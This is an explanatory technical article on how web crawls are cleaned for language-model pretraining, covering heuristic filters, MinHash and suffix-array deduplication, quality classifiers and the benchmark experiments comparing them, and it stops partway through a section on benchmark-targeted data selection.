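# Quality filtering and deduplication of web-scale pretraining data

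## How web text is cleaned before training

Quality filtering and deduplication turn raw crawls of the web into text fit for training a language model. A language model is a neural network that acquires most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about 0.8 of an English word. Most open pretraining datasets start from the web, and their makers discard most of what they start with. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran one well-known recipe over a random sample of crawled text and kept 2.1 percent of the tokens.

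Researchers test whether discarding text helps by training models on different versions of the data and comparing them. One measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in some held-out text, averaged over all the tokens. Lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, while a loss of 3.4 corresponds to a typical probability of one in thirty. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.4 is a perplexity of about 30. The other measure is the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU.

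Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. The standard approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a testbed for comparing datasets, trains a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. That takes 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,700 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The token count includes repeats, so four epochs (full passes) over 100 billion tokens take as much compute as one epoch over 400 billion. For the same number of training tokens, a smaller, cleaner dataset therefore changes the text the model is trained on but not the compute required.

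Cleaning usually starts with Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Li and colleagues extracted the text of every snapshot from before 2023 and got 200 billion unfiltered documents containing 240 trillion tokens.

### Extracting the text and finding the English

A crawler downloads web pages as HTML, the markup a browser uses to display them, in which the main text is mixed with menus, cookie notices and scripts. Common Crawl publishes both the original HTML (WARC files) and a ready-made plain-text version (WET files). Many open datasets used the plain text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text and boilerplate in it, so they extracted text from the HTML with an open-source tool called trafilatura. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse, which led to similar models and ran eight times faster than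 trafilatura. In both groups' experiments, models trained on re-extracted text performed better than models trained on the ready-made version.

Next, a small classifier predicts the language of each page and assigns a probability to that prediction. The probability required to keep a page varies widely. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, required 99 percent for C4, the dataset they built for Google's T5 model, whereas Penedo and colleagues accept 65 percent for FineWeb. In the sample of Mohri and colleagues, an English filter alone left 28.2 percent of the tokens, so language filtering can remove more than two thirds of a crawl before any quality filtering.

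### Hand-written rules

The remaining text is mostly English, but much of it is still useless. Raffel and colleagues found that most of the text in Common Crawl was gibberish or boilerplate, so they built the C4 dataset using heuristic filters, which are rules that drop lines or pages by their surface features. Two years later, DeepMind used a different set of rules for its Gopher model, documented in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Gopher's rules mostly measure proportions over a whole page, while C4's detect short lines and telltale strings.

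| Dataset | What the rule removes | Junk it catches |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lines that do not end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus, buttons, headings |
| C4 | Lines under 3 words; pages under 5 sentences | Navigation fragments, error messages |
| C4 | Lines with the word "Javascript" | Warnings to switch Javascript on |
| C4 | Pages with "lorem ipsum" | Placeholder text |
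| C4 | Pages with a curly bracket | Program code |
| C4 | Pages with any word on a public list of obscenities | Pornography, offensive text |
| C4 | All but one copy of any repeated three-sentence span | Boilerplate shared between pages |
| Gopher | Pages under 50 or over 100,000 words | Stubs, giant dumps |
| Gopher | Pages with a mean word length outside 3 to 10 characters | Symbol strings, run-together text |
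| Gopher | Pages with more than one hash sign, or one ellipsis, per ten words | Hashtag lists, cut-off teasers |
| Gopher | Pages with over 90 percent of lines starting with a bullet, or over 30 percent ending in an ellipsis | Link lists, article previews |
| Gopher | Pages where under 80 percent of words contain a letter | Tables of numbers |
| Gopher | Pages without at least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | "English" pages with no coherent English |

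The DeepMind team described the text it wanted to remove only in general terms (machine-generated pages, keyword lists written for search engines, social media text without context). Except for the last rule, it did not say which kind of junk each threshold was meant to remove.

Gopher's list also covers repetition within a page. It removes a page if more than 30 percent of its lines or paragraphs are duplicates, or if those duplicates contain more than 20 percent of its characters. It also sets limits for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The most frequent two-word sequence may cover at most 20 percent of the characters, the most frequent three-word sequence 18 percent, and the most frequent four-word sequence 16 percent. For longer sequences, the test adds up all the repeated ones, and the limit falls from 15 percent at five words to 10 percent at ten. The researchers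 had noticed that heavy repetition tends to accompany uninformative content, and they suspected that repetitive training text is partly why language models get stuck in loops. On its own, the repetition test left 45.3 percent of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. The stop-word rule (the last in the table) left 50.4 percent on its own, but that sample included every language, so some of what the rule removed was text that a language filter would have removed anyway.

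Such crude rules also remove useful text. The curly-bracket rule removes programming tutorials along with stray code, and C4's obscenity rule removes a whole page if it contains one listed word. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch filter instead of a word list because earlier work had found that word lists disproportionately remove inoffensive text associated with minority groups. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) built a German pipeline at the Fraunhofer research institute, described in *From Data to Device*. It uses a word list but removes a page only when profanities exceed 0.5 percent of its words.

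Penedo and colleagues found that C4's punctuation rule removes the most text, about 30 percent of all tokens, compared with 2.8 percent for the curly-bracket rule and under 0.5 percent each for the "lorem ipsum" and Javascript rules. They dropped the punctuation rule and looked for a substitute that would remove less text. They computed more than 50 measures on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, selected the measures whose distributions differed, and set each threshold where the worse version began to predominate. This produced 16 candidate filters, and they kept three after training tests. FineWeb removes a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three filters remove about 22 percent of the tokens.

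The pipeline in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) still uses Gopher's limits on page length, word length and stop words. It runs these quick checks first so that steps needing more compute process fewer pages. Languages other than English need their own stop words. *FineWeb2* (2025) selects every word above a set frequency in a reference text, because a fixed number of words would suit some languages badly. German, for example, has *der*, *die* and *das* where English has "the". This method also needed corrections, because the Wikipedias of some languages contain so much English that English words ranked highest.

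### Removing repeated text

Pages that pass every rule can still be duplicates, because crawlers revisit the same sites, newspapers reprint the same articles, and shops generate pages from templates. Duplicates use up compute and make a model more likely to memorize passages and recite them. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage 61,036 times in C4, even though Raffel and colleagues had already deduplicated the dataset. C4's rule compares three-sentence spans, so it can miss this two-sentence passage wherever the neighboring sentences differ.

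Identical pages are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each page's text into a short number. Pages with the same text get the same number, so the pipeline keeps one page per number. This method misses duplicates that differ by even one character.

Lee and colleagues use a suffix array to find long passages that recur inside otherwise different pages. They join the whole dataset into one string and alphabetically sort its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. The array stores only the suffixes' starting positions. In their toy example, "banana", the sorted suffixes are *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*, so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Any string that occurs twice begins two suffixes, and sorting puts those two side by side. For example, "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the suffixes *ana* and *anana* are neighbors. Comparing each suffix with the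 next therefore finds every repeat, in time proportional to the length of the text instead of its square. Lee and colleagues set the minimum length of a repeat at 50 tokens and remove one of the two copies. In C4, repeats of at least that length made up 7.18 percent of the tokens.

Templated pages can also escape this, because the names and dates break the shared text into short pieces. Lee and colleagues show two flight advertisements from C4 that differ only in the airports, countries, months and number of flights a week. Catching these requires measuring similarity between whole pages, which MinHash makes possible without comparing every pair.

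Jaccard similarity measures how alike two pages are. Each page is treated as a set of overlapping n-grams (five words long in FineWeb), and the similarity is the number of n-grams found in both pages divided by the number found in either. A 100-word page has 96 five-word sequences if none recurs. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 91 sequences out of 101, a similarity of 0.90. Changing three scattered words lowers the similarity to 81 out of 111, or 0.73.

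The next step uses a hash function to give every n-gram on a page an effectively random number and keeps only the smallest. Two pages get the same minimum exactly when the n-gram with the smallest number in their combined set belongs to both. Every n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the two minimums match equals the Jaccard similarity, s. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, so every page gets a signature of 112 numbers, whatever its length.

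Comparing signatures pair by pair would still take far too long, so the pipeline cuts each signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. A computer finds such pairs by lookup, since pages with the same eight numbers land in the same slot. The probability follows in a few steps:

- All 8 numbers in one band agree with probability s⁸.
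- A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸.
- All 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.
- The pair is a match with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At s = 0.75, s⁸ is 0.100 and 0.900¹⁴ is about 0.23, so the method catches 77 percent of such pairs. It catches about 5 percent of pairs at s = 0.5 and over 99.9 percent at s = 0.9. The 100-word page with three changed words has roughly a 69 percent chance of removal.

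Using more hashes makes the cut-off sharper. Lee and colleagues use 450 bands of 20, or 9,000 hashes. By the same formula, this catches over 99 percent of pairs at s = 0.8, compared with 92 percent for FineWeb's setting, and only 0.04 percent of pairs at s = 0.5. Penedo and colleagues used fewer hashes for FineWeb, accepting a less sharp cut-off to save computing and storage. If pages A and B both match C, all three join one cluster even when A and B do not match each other, and FineWeb keeps one page from the cluster at random. To guard against false matches, Lee and colleagues also require an edit similarity above 0.8, a score that falls with the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. FineWeb applies MinHash to each crawl separately, after training tests in which deduplication across all 96 crawls brought little gain.

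### Learned quality classifiers

After these steps, the text is readable English with most of the copies removed, but much of it is still advertising and index pages. A quality classifier scores each document so that the pipeline can keep the best. DeepMind chose not to use one for Gopher because it worried that a classifier trained on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia might favor one demographic and erase dialects. It also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing model assigns them, but noted that repetitive text scores well despite its poor quality. Most later developers have accepted the risk of bias because classifiers did well in training comparisons.

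FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, selected for educational value by a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Penedo and colleagues first had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. Under their prompt, a page earns its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, its third for coherently introducing concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The researchers focused the prompt on school-level teaching so that the grader would not favor highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers. Grading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained the small model on the grades. It uses an existing text-embedding model to convert each page into a list of numbers, then predicts the grade from those numbers with linear regression.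 Scoring the whole dataset took 6,000 H100 hours, and keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens.

On 50,000 held-back pages, the small model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82 percent. This score measures agreement with Llama's grades and is little evidence that the grades identify pages useful for training. The filter also increases the share of pages about education, history and politics, and reduces the share about business, entertainment and travel. DeepMind was concerned about the same kind of effect, though more for people and dialects than for topics. Gold and colleagues used the same method for German, with a model from the French company Mistral as the grader, and chose a threshold of 2 because 3 brought no further improvement.

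The DCLM recipe treats quality as resemblance to a set of positive examples. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a fast linear classifier that uses the words and word pairs in a document, on about 400,000 examples, half positive and half negative. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The negatives were a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication. In their tests, these positives worked better than Wikipedia and other conventional choices. The pipeline ranks all documents and keeps the top tenth, so it would keep the same share of any pool regardless of quality, whereas FineWeb-Edu keeps documents that reach a fixed grade.

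### The Olmo 3 pipeline

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI combined these methods for a family of open models in December 2025. The institute began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, from 2013 to the end of 2024.

| After this step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and English filter | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
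| MinHash | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The filters ran in a fixed order: a blocklist of web addresses, page length, symbols, internal repetition, boilerplate lines such as "items in cart", English, and finally some checks on suspicious sentences. Length limits alone removed about 40 percent of all documents, and the symbol rules another 22 percent. The English filter removed only 2.4 percent, mainly because it ran late. The team regards the order of the filters as interchangeable and put the language classifier late so that it would run on fewer pages. The whole stage cost about $11,300 in rented computing, far less than the training run.

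In principle, removing exact copies first doesn't change which pages remain after MinHash, but it takes much less computation per page. For MinHash, the team used 26 bands of 11 hashes, checked the resulting clusters for false matches, and kept the most recently crawled version of each page. They ran MinHash separately on 32 slices of the data, so near-copies in different slices remained. They then used a suffix array to find every stretch of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. This step removed 14 percent of the text but hardly changed the number of documents.

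A classifier then sorted the documents into 24 topics, and a fastText quality classifier, trained on DCLM's positive examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations, ranked them within each topic. For each topic, the team discarded the bottom 40 percent by quality and sampled the rest at a rate that rose with the score, with up to seven copies of documents in the top 5 percent. They reasoned that duplication on the web is a weak sign of quality at best and that a few repeats of a good document do little harm, so it is better to remove all the accidental repetition and choose what to repeat. Many middling documents also dropped out, and the final training mix has 4.51 trillion tokens of web text from 3.15 billion distinct documents, about a third of those that survived deduplication. The team tested this schedule by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, in a setup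 that imitated the shortage of good text in the full run. On question-answering tasks, the schedule reached a loss of 1.000 bits per byte, against 1.031 for the best plain cut-off, which kept the top 30 percent.

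## Training comparisons at a fixed budget

To test a cleaning step fairly, researchers train two models with the same architecture and number of parameters on the same number of tokens, one on text from before the step and one on text from after it. If the second model scores higher, the remaining text was more useful per token. This comparison does not account for scarcity, because a filter that discards nine tenths of the pool incurs no penalty as long as enough text remains for a single pass.

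Scores also vary by chance, so for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the results. These models had 1.71 billion parameters and were trained on 28 billion tokens in most filter tests and 350 billion in the longer ones. Training more than 70 such models took about 80,000 H100 hours. The scores of small models can predict those of larger ones reasonably well. When Li and colleagues compared ten datasets, the scores of 412-million-parameter models correlated at 0.84 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for 2.8-billion-parameter models.

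MMLU and CORE scores recur below. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. CORE, from DCLM, averages 22 tasks, each rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Other studies average raw accuracy over their own selection of tasks, so their numbers are comparable within a study but not between studies. The results from 2021 to 2024 are old, and their models are small by current standards, but most later pipelines build on them.

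### What duplicates do to a model

In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that 3.0 percent of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates, as were 13.6 percent in the news collection RealNews and 0.4 percent in English Wikipedia. Most clusters in C4 were pairs, but one had 250,933 members. The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages. Each model made about two passes over its version, so those given deduplicated text were trained on somewhat fewer tokens. The budget was therefore not strictly fixed, and the difference put deduplication at a disadvantage.

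Deduplication had its clearest effect on memorization. The researchers generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and counted every token that belonged to a 50-token stretch copied from the training text. After one epoch, these tokens made up 1.93 percent of the output from the model trained on the original data, 0.19 percent with near-duplicates removed and 0.14 percent with repeated passages removed. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation over 40 percent of the time.

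Duplicates also distort evaluation, because copies of test text end up in the training set. In C4, 4.6 percent of held-out documents had a near-copy in the training data, and in RealNews 14.4 percent did. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out sentences with near-copies in its training data and 23.6 on those without.

The evidence that deduplication makes a better model was weaker. Models trained on the three versions of C4 had similar perplexity on held-out C4 text without duplicates. Removing repeated passages from the training data lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, while repeated runs of a smaller model differed by about 1 point. Lee and colleagues did not test the models on benchmark tasks. They also counted all verbatim recall as a fault, though they acknowledged that people may want a model to remember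 a famous quotation.

### Filtered web text against curated collections

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether web text alone could produce a strong model. Many developers at the time believed it could not, and they mixed in books, papers and other curated sources. The RefinedWeb dataset contains only web text, cleaned with heuristic filters and deduplication, and the researchers deliberately left out Wikipedia and similar sites. The main curated dataset they compared it with was The Pile, a popular mixture with 18 percent web text. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, in percent.

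| Training text | 1B parameters, 27B tokens | 3B parameters, 60B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English web text before filtering | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| After heuristic filters | 54.3 | 58.2 |
| After deduplication too (RefinedWeb) | 56.2 | 59.8 |
| C4 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 57.9 |

Models trained on RefinedWeb scored 2.8 and 1.9 points higher than models trained on The Pile, but only 0.5 and 0.2 points higher than models trained on C4, which is also pure web text. In a longer test, models with 1 and 7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb also outperformed models trained on The Pile, including a 1-billion-parameter control from the same team.

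The researchers then applied their two stages separately to four older datasets. Deduplication raised the score on all four, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and the largest gain came on a dataset whose publishers had left the duplicates in. The heuristic filters raised the score on three and lowered it by 0.4 points on the fourth, so rules tuned on one source may need adjusting for another.

Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on CORE, ahead of RedPajama (35.3) and Dolma (35.0), which both include curated sources, and C4 (34.2). They also replaced a third of the text in several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, forum answers and code, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The added sources raised C4's score from 23.7 to 25.9 and RefinedWeb's from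 25.1 to 26.5, but lowered the score of their own classifier-filtered dataset from 31.1 to 29.9. Curated sources apparently help less as the web text gets cleaner, at least on CORE, which mostly tests language understanding. Li and colleagues' final models were weaker at mathematics and code, where specialized sources still help.

### Gains from quality classifiers

Penedo and colleagues found that every stage of the FineWeb pipeline improved the average score. The three filters they designed added about 1 point, and the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu added about 2 more. The classifier had a much larger effect on knowledge questions. For a model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, it raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. The MMLU gain increased the margin over guessing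 by half, from 8 points to 12. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on this test, took 300 billion tokens to reach that level.

Measured by perplexity, a model trained on data filtered with the same classifier was worse than one trained on plain FineWeb at predicting general web crawls, Reddit and Twitter, but better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge benchmarks and on others such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene.

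The FineWeb-Edu experiment compared one classifier with no classifier. Li and colleagues compared seven selection methods, all applied to web text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens each.

| Selection method | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Most-linked pages (PageRank), top 20 percent | 26.1 |
| Removing pages similar in meaning | 27.1 |
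| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small model | 29.0 |
| Words among a small model's likeliest choices | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Three of the seven selection methods did worse than no selection. The best method was a very simple classifier, whose results depended heavily on its positive examples. In tests with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, it scored 41.0 with instruction data and Reddit explanations as positive examples, but 35.7 with Wikipedia and 37.5 with a mixture modeled on the one used for GPT-3. Keeping the top 20 percent of documents instead of the top 10 percent lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Text extraction mattered about as much as the classifier. At the smaller scale, models trained on text extracted with resiliparse scored 24.1,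 while those trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text scored 20.7.

Trained on 138 billion tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 on CORE with the DCLM dataset and 38.7 with FineWeb-Edu. Doubling the tokens raised the scores to 48.9 and 41.9, which widened the gap, and on MMLU the model scored 50.8 percent with DCLM and 37.3 percent with FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens and reached 63.7 percent on MMLU. MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open data, had scored 57.1 percent after 4.5 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 percent after 15 trillion. These last comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in more than their web text. The DCLM run also included code and mathematics, and its final mixture was 30 percent mathematical data.

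A classifier trained on questions and answers might select pages that contain the test questions. To check this, Li and colleagues removed matching questions and answers for MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again. The scores did not fall (MMLU went from 51.8 to 52.7 percent), so leaked questions probably do not explain the classifier's advantage. The classifier might still favor text written in the style of the tests, which this check could not detect.

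### The dispute over global deduplication

Lee and colleagues recommended thorough deduplication, and Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, at first assumed that more deduplication would be better. They ran MinHash over all 96 crawls together, starting with the newest and removing text from older crawls that had already appeared in newer ones. The oldest crawls lost up to 90 percent of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than one trained on data without deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

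FineWeb examined the effect of global deduplication on one crawl from late 2013, where it had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. Deduplicating the removed text on its own left 171 billion tokens. A model trained on these tokens performed better than one trained on the kept text, which contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Deduplicating each crawl separately instead produced 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on this data matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

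The explanation is that global deduplication removes the extra weight pages get from appearing in many crawls. Suppose a useful page appears in 50 crawls and a spam page in only one. Deduplicating each crawl separately leaves 50 copies of the useful page, so a random sample is about 50 times as likely to include it. Global deduplication leaves one copy of each, so both pages are equally likely to be sampled. Penedo and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from deduplicating clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deduplicating clusters with fewer than about 100 can do harm.

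Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated the value of the duplicated pages from the effect of training on duplicates. They used the 3.8-trillion-token DCLM dataset, which still contains many duplicates because its makers deduplicated each slice separately. They drew four samples of 138 billion tokens, each in a different way, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample.

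| How they drew the sample | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate globally, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample uniformly | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of pages with at least 7 copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Uniform sampling takes less than 4 percent of the dataset, so even a page with ten copies will usually appear once or not at all. The model therefore gets the often-copied pages without much repetition. Keeping whole groups preserves the repetition of the full dataset and had the worst result. The method in the last row discards over 96 percent of the documents and still beats uniform sampling on CORE. Often-copied pages tend to be better training data, but training on their repeated copies harms the model.

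Li and colleagues had trained nominally the same model on the same data and got 44.1 on CORE and 38.3 percent on MMLU. That suggests the 2.7-point penalty for global deduplication on CORE is more than noise, though a difference of a few points on MMLU could be noise. But the penalty depends on the deduplication tool. Fang and colleagues got 43.6 on CORE with a version of the dataset that another team had deduplicated globally, only 0.8 points below uniform sampling. With about 12 billion parameters the difference was 1.7 points, and when they repeated each sample for ten epochs, the deduplicated version was slightly ahead on CORE, 49.5 to 49.0.

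Small experiments can also be misleading, because the same recipe leaves a larger share of duplicates in a larger pool. The DCLM recipe left 33 percent near-duplicates when applied to the benchmark's largest pool for 7-billion-parameter models, and 83 percent when applied to twenty times as many crawl files.

Fang and colleagues propose choosing how many copies of each page to use. They removed the duplicates, ranked each page by the worse of its classifier rank and its duplicate-count rank, and took one copy of each top-ranked page. The resulting model scored 46.1 on CORE and 46.0 on MMLU, better than any row in the table. When they shrank the pool to 280 billion tokens, including duplicates, there were fewer good pages, and the best method was to use up to five copies of a page, with more copies for higher classifier scores. This scored 41.2 on CORE, compared with 34.1 with the pool's original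 duplicates.

The number of copies is an imperfect guide to quality, however. *FineWeb2* deduplicated globally within each of nine languages and trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The benefit of deduplication varied greatly between languages, with no clear relation to how much text a language had. Heuristic filters removed an above-average share of the pages with no copies and of the most-copied pages, so the best text tended to have an intermediate number of copies. *FineWeb2* used these removal rates to set how many times each page would appear in the training data, from one to ten. This "rehydration" improved the models further, even in languages where deduplication had done little.

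Recent developers have mostly kept global deduplication and made repetition a separate decision, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. *K2-V2* (2025) describes removing near-duplicates across 99 crawls and curated data, mainly to control later repetition. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deduplicates the entire data mixture and keeps the copy that ranks higher by source and quality. Deduplicating in slices takes less compute, but a pipeline that never compares copies in different slices cannot count how often a text occurs overall, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. FineWeb's result is therefore evidence against giving every surviving page equal weight, and much weaker evidence against finding all the duplicates.

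### What the classifiers select

In these experiments, "quality" means whatever raises benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training text. Classifiers are commonly said to find web pages that resemble a small, trusted reference set, which developers would train on directly if it were large enough. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this account with models of 350 million parameters. They trained classifiers with several reference sets and kept varying shares of a large web dataset, always enough to avoid repeating text in training.

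Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, but the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. If the filter worked by resemblance to the reference set, stricter filtering should have lowered this loss too. With two of the reference sets, OpenOrca (instructions with answers) and KnowledgePile (web pages rich in knowledge), the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the reference text than no filter. The exception was a classifier that used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set: both measures improved together as the filter became stricter.

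The reason lies in what a classifier computes. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of document x in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability in the web data. With equal numbers of examples from each, an ideal classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r / (r + 1), where r = p_ref(x) / p_web(x).

The score rises with r, so the filter ranks documents by a likelihood ratio. A document scores high if its kind of text is much more common in the reference set than on the web. Suppose encyclopedic prose makes up 40 percent of the reference set and 20 percent of the web data, while worked exam answers make up 10 percent and 1 percent. Their ratios are 2 and 10. A filter that keeps the top 1 percent would keep only exam answers, and the model would train on no encyclopedic prose, even though it makes up 40 percent of the reference set.

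Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss kept falling on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The top-scoring parts were also the closest to ARC-Easy in an embedding space, which would explain why benchmark scores improved anyway. Sampling web text to match the whole reference set instead produced a model that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the benchmark.

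They also proposed a stricter test of quality, under which text counts as clean if training on it gives a lower loss *on dirty text* than training on the dirty text does. They tried the test on datasets in which they had shuffled the words of some documents, and training on less shuffled data usually gave a lower loss even on more shuffled data. The classifier's quality rankings did not pass the test. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu similarly predict Wikipedia better but the broad web worse. However, a developer who wants a model to answer questions may not care how well it predicts spam.

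*The Data-Quality Illusion*, the first version of the paper, appeared in 2025. It drew a mainly negative conclusion and disputed that classifier scores capture a meaningful notion of quality. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, was retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. It keeps that objection but is more favorable to the method, recommending classifiers for removing bad text at scale but not for selecting a tiny "golden" subset. The lay summary on the conference page is closer in emphasis to the first version. It warns that current filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

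The main new evidence comes from an experiment in which Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web data twice. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the data, then trained a second classifier using that selection as a new, ample reference set. A model trained on the top 1 percent from the second round reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the new reference set. This mainly shows a strict filter beating a loose one, because the reference set was itself a loosely filtered part of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues take it as proof that filtered data can beat the high-quality set itself. The result fits DCLM's findings on thresholds better than it fits the advice against small subsets, and it leaves open how filtered web text would compare with an equally large collection chosen by people.

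## Scaling studies that express the gain as compute

Point gains on different benchmarks have no common unit, so researchers convert them into training compute. For example, training on FineWeb-Edu matched the MMLU score from training on Matrix with about an eighth of the tokens, which means about an eighth of the compute if the models are the same size. The compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute needed to reach a given score, in this case about 8. Effective compute is the actual training compute times the compute multiplier.

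The multiplier may be different at another score. To find out, researchers train models with several compute budgets on each dataset and draw a curve of score against compute for each. The multiplier at a given score is the horizontal gap between the curves. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Score | Operations needed, unfiltered text | Operations needed, filtered text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
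| 40 | 10²⁰ | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ | 8 |
| 50 | 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 4 |
| 60 | 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 |

A run of 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations on the filtered text has an effective compute of 10²¹, because a run on the unfiltered text would need that much to reach the same score. The multiplier shrinks as scores rise because ten more points take 10 times the compute on unfiltered text but 20 times on filtered text. If they took 10 times on both, the multiplier would stay at 8. If the trend in the table continued, the two curves would meet at a score of 70, and above that score filtering would increase the compute needed.

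### Selecting text that resembles the benchmarks

Developers usually adjust their filters until benchmark scores improve. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple made this aim explicit with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions. They used an embedding model to place 10 million sampled documents and the questions, with their answers, in one space where similar texts lie close together. For each question, they ranked the documents by similarity, and they then gave each document its best rank across all the questions. A page scores well if it is very close to one question, even if it is far from all the others. They trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top tenth of the sample, ran it over the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents, up to 10 percent of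 the pool's tokens.

To measure compute multipliers, they trained over 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, using roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations each. They compared datasets by benchmark accuracy rather than training loss, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality. They fitted one curve that predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the model's size and number of training tokens, and another that predicts accuracy from that loss. At each level of accuracy, they divided the compute needed with one dataset by the compute needed with the other, then averaged the ratios.

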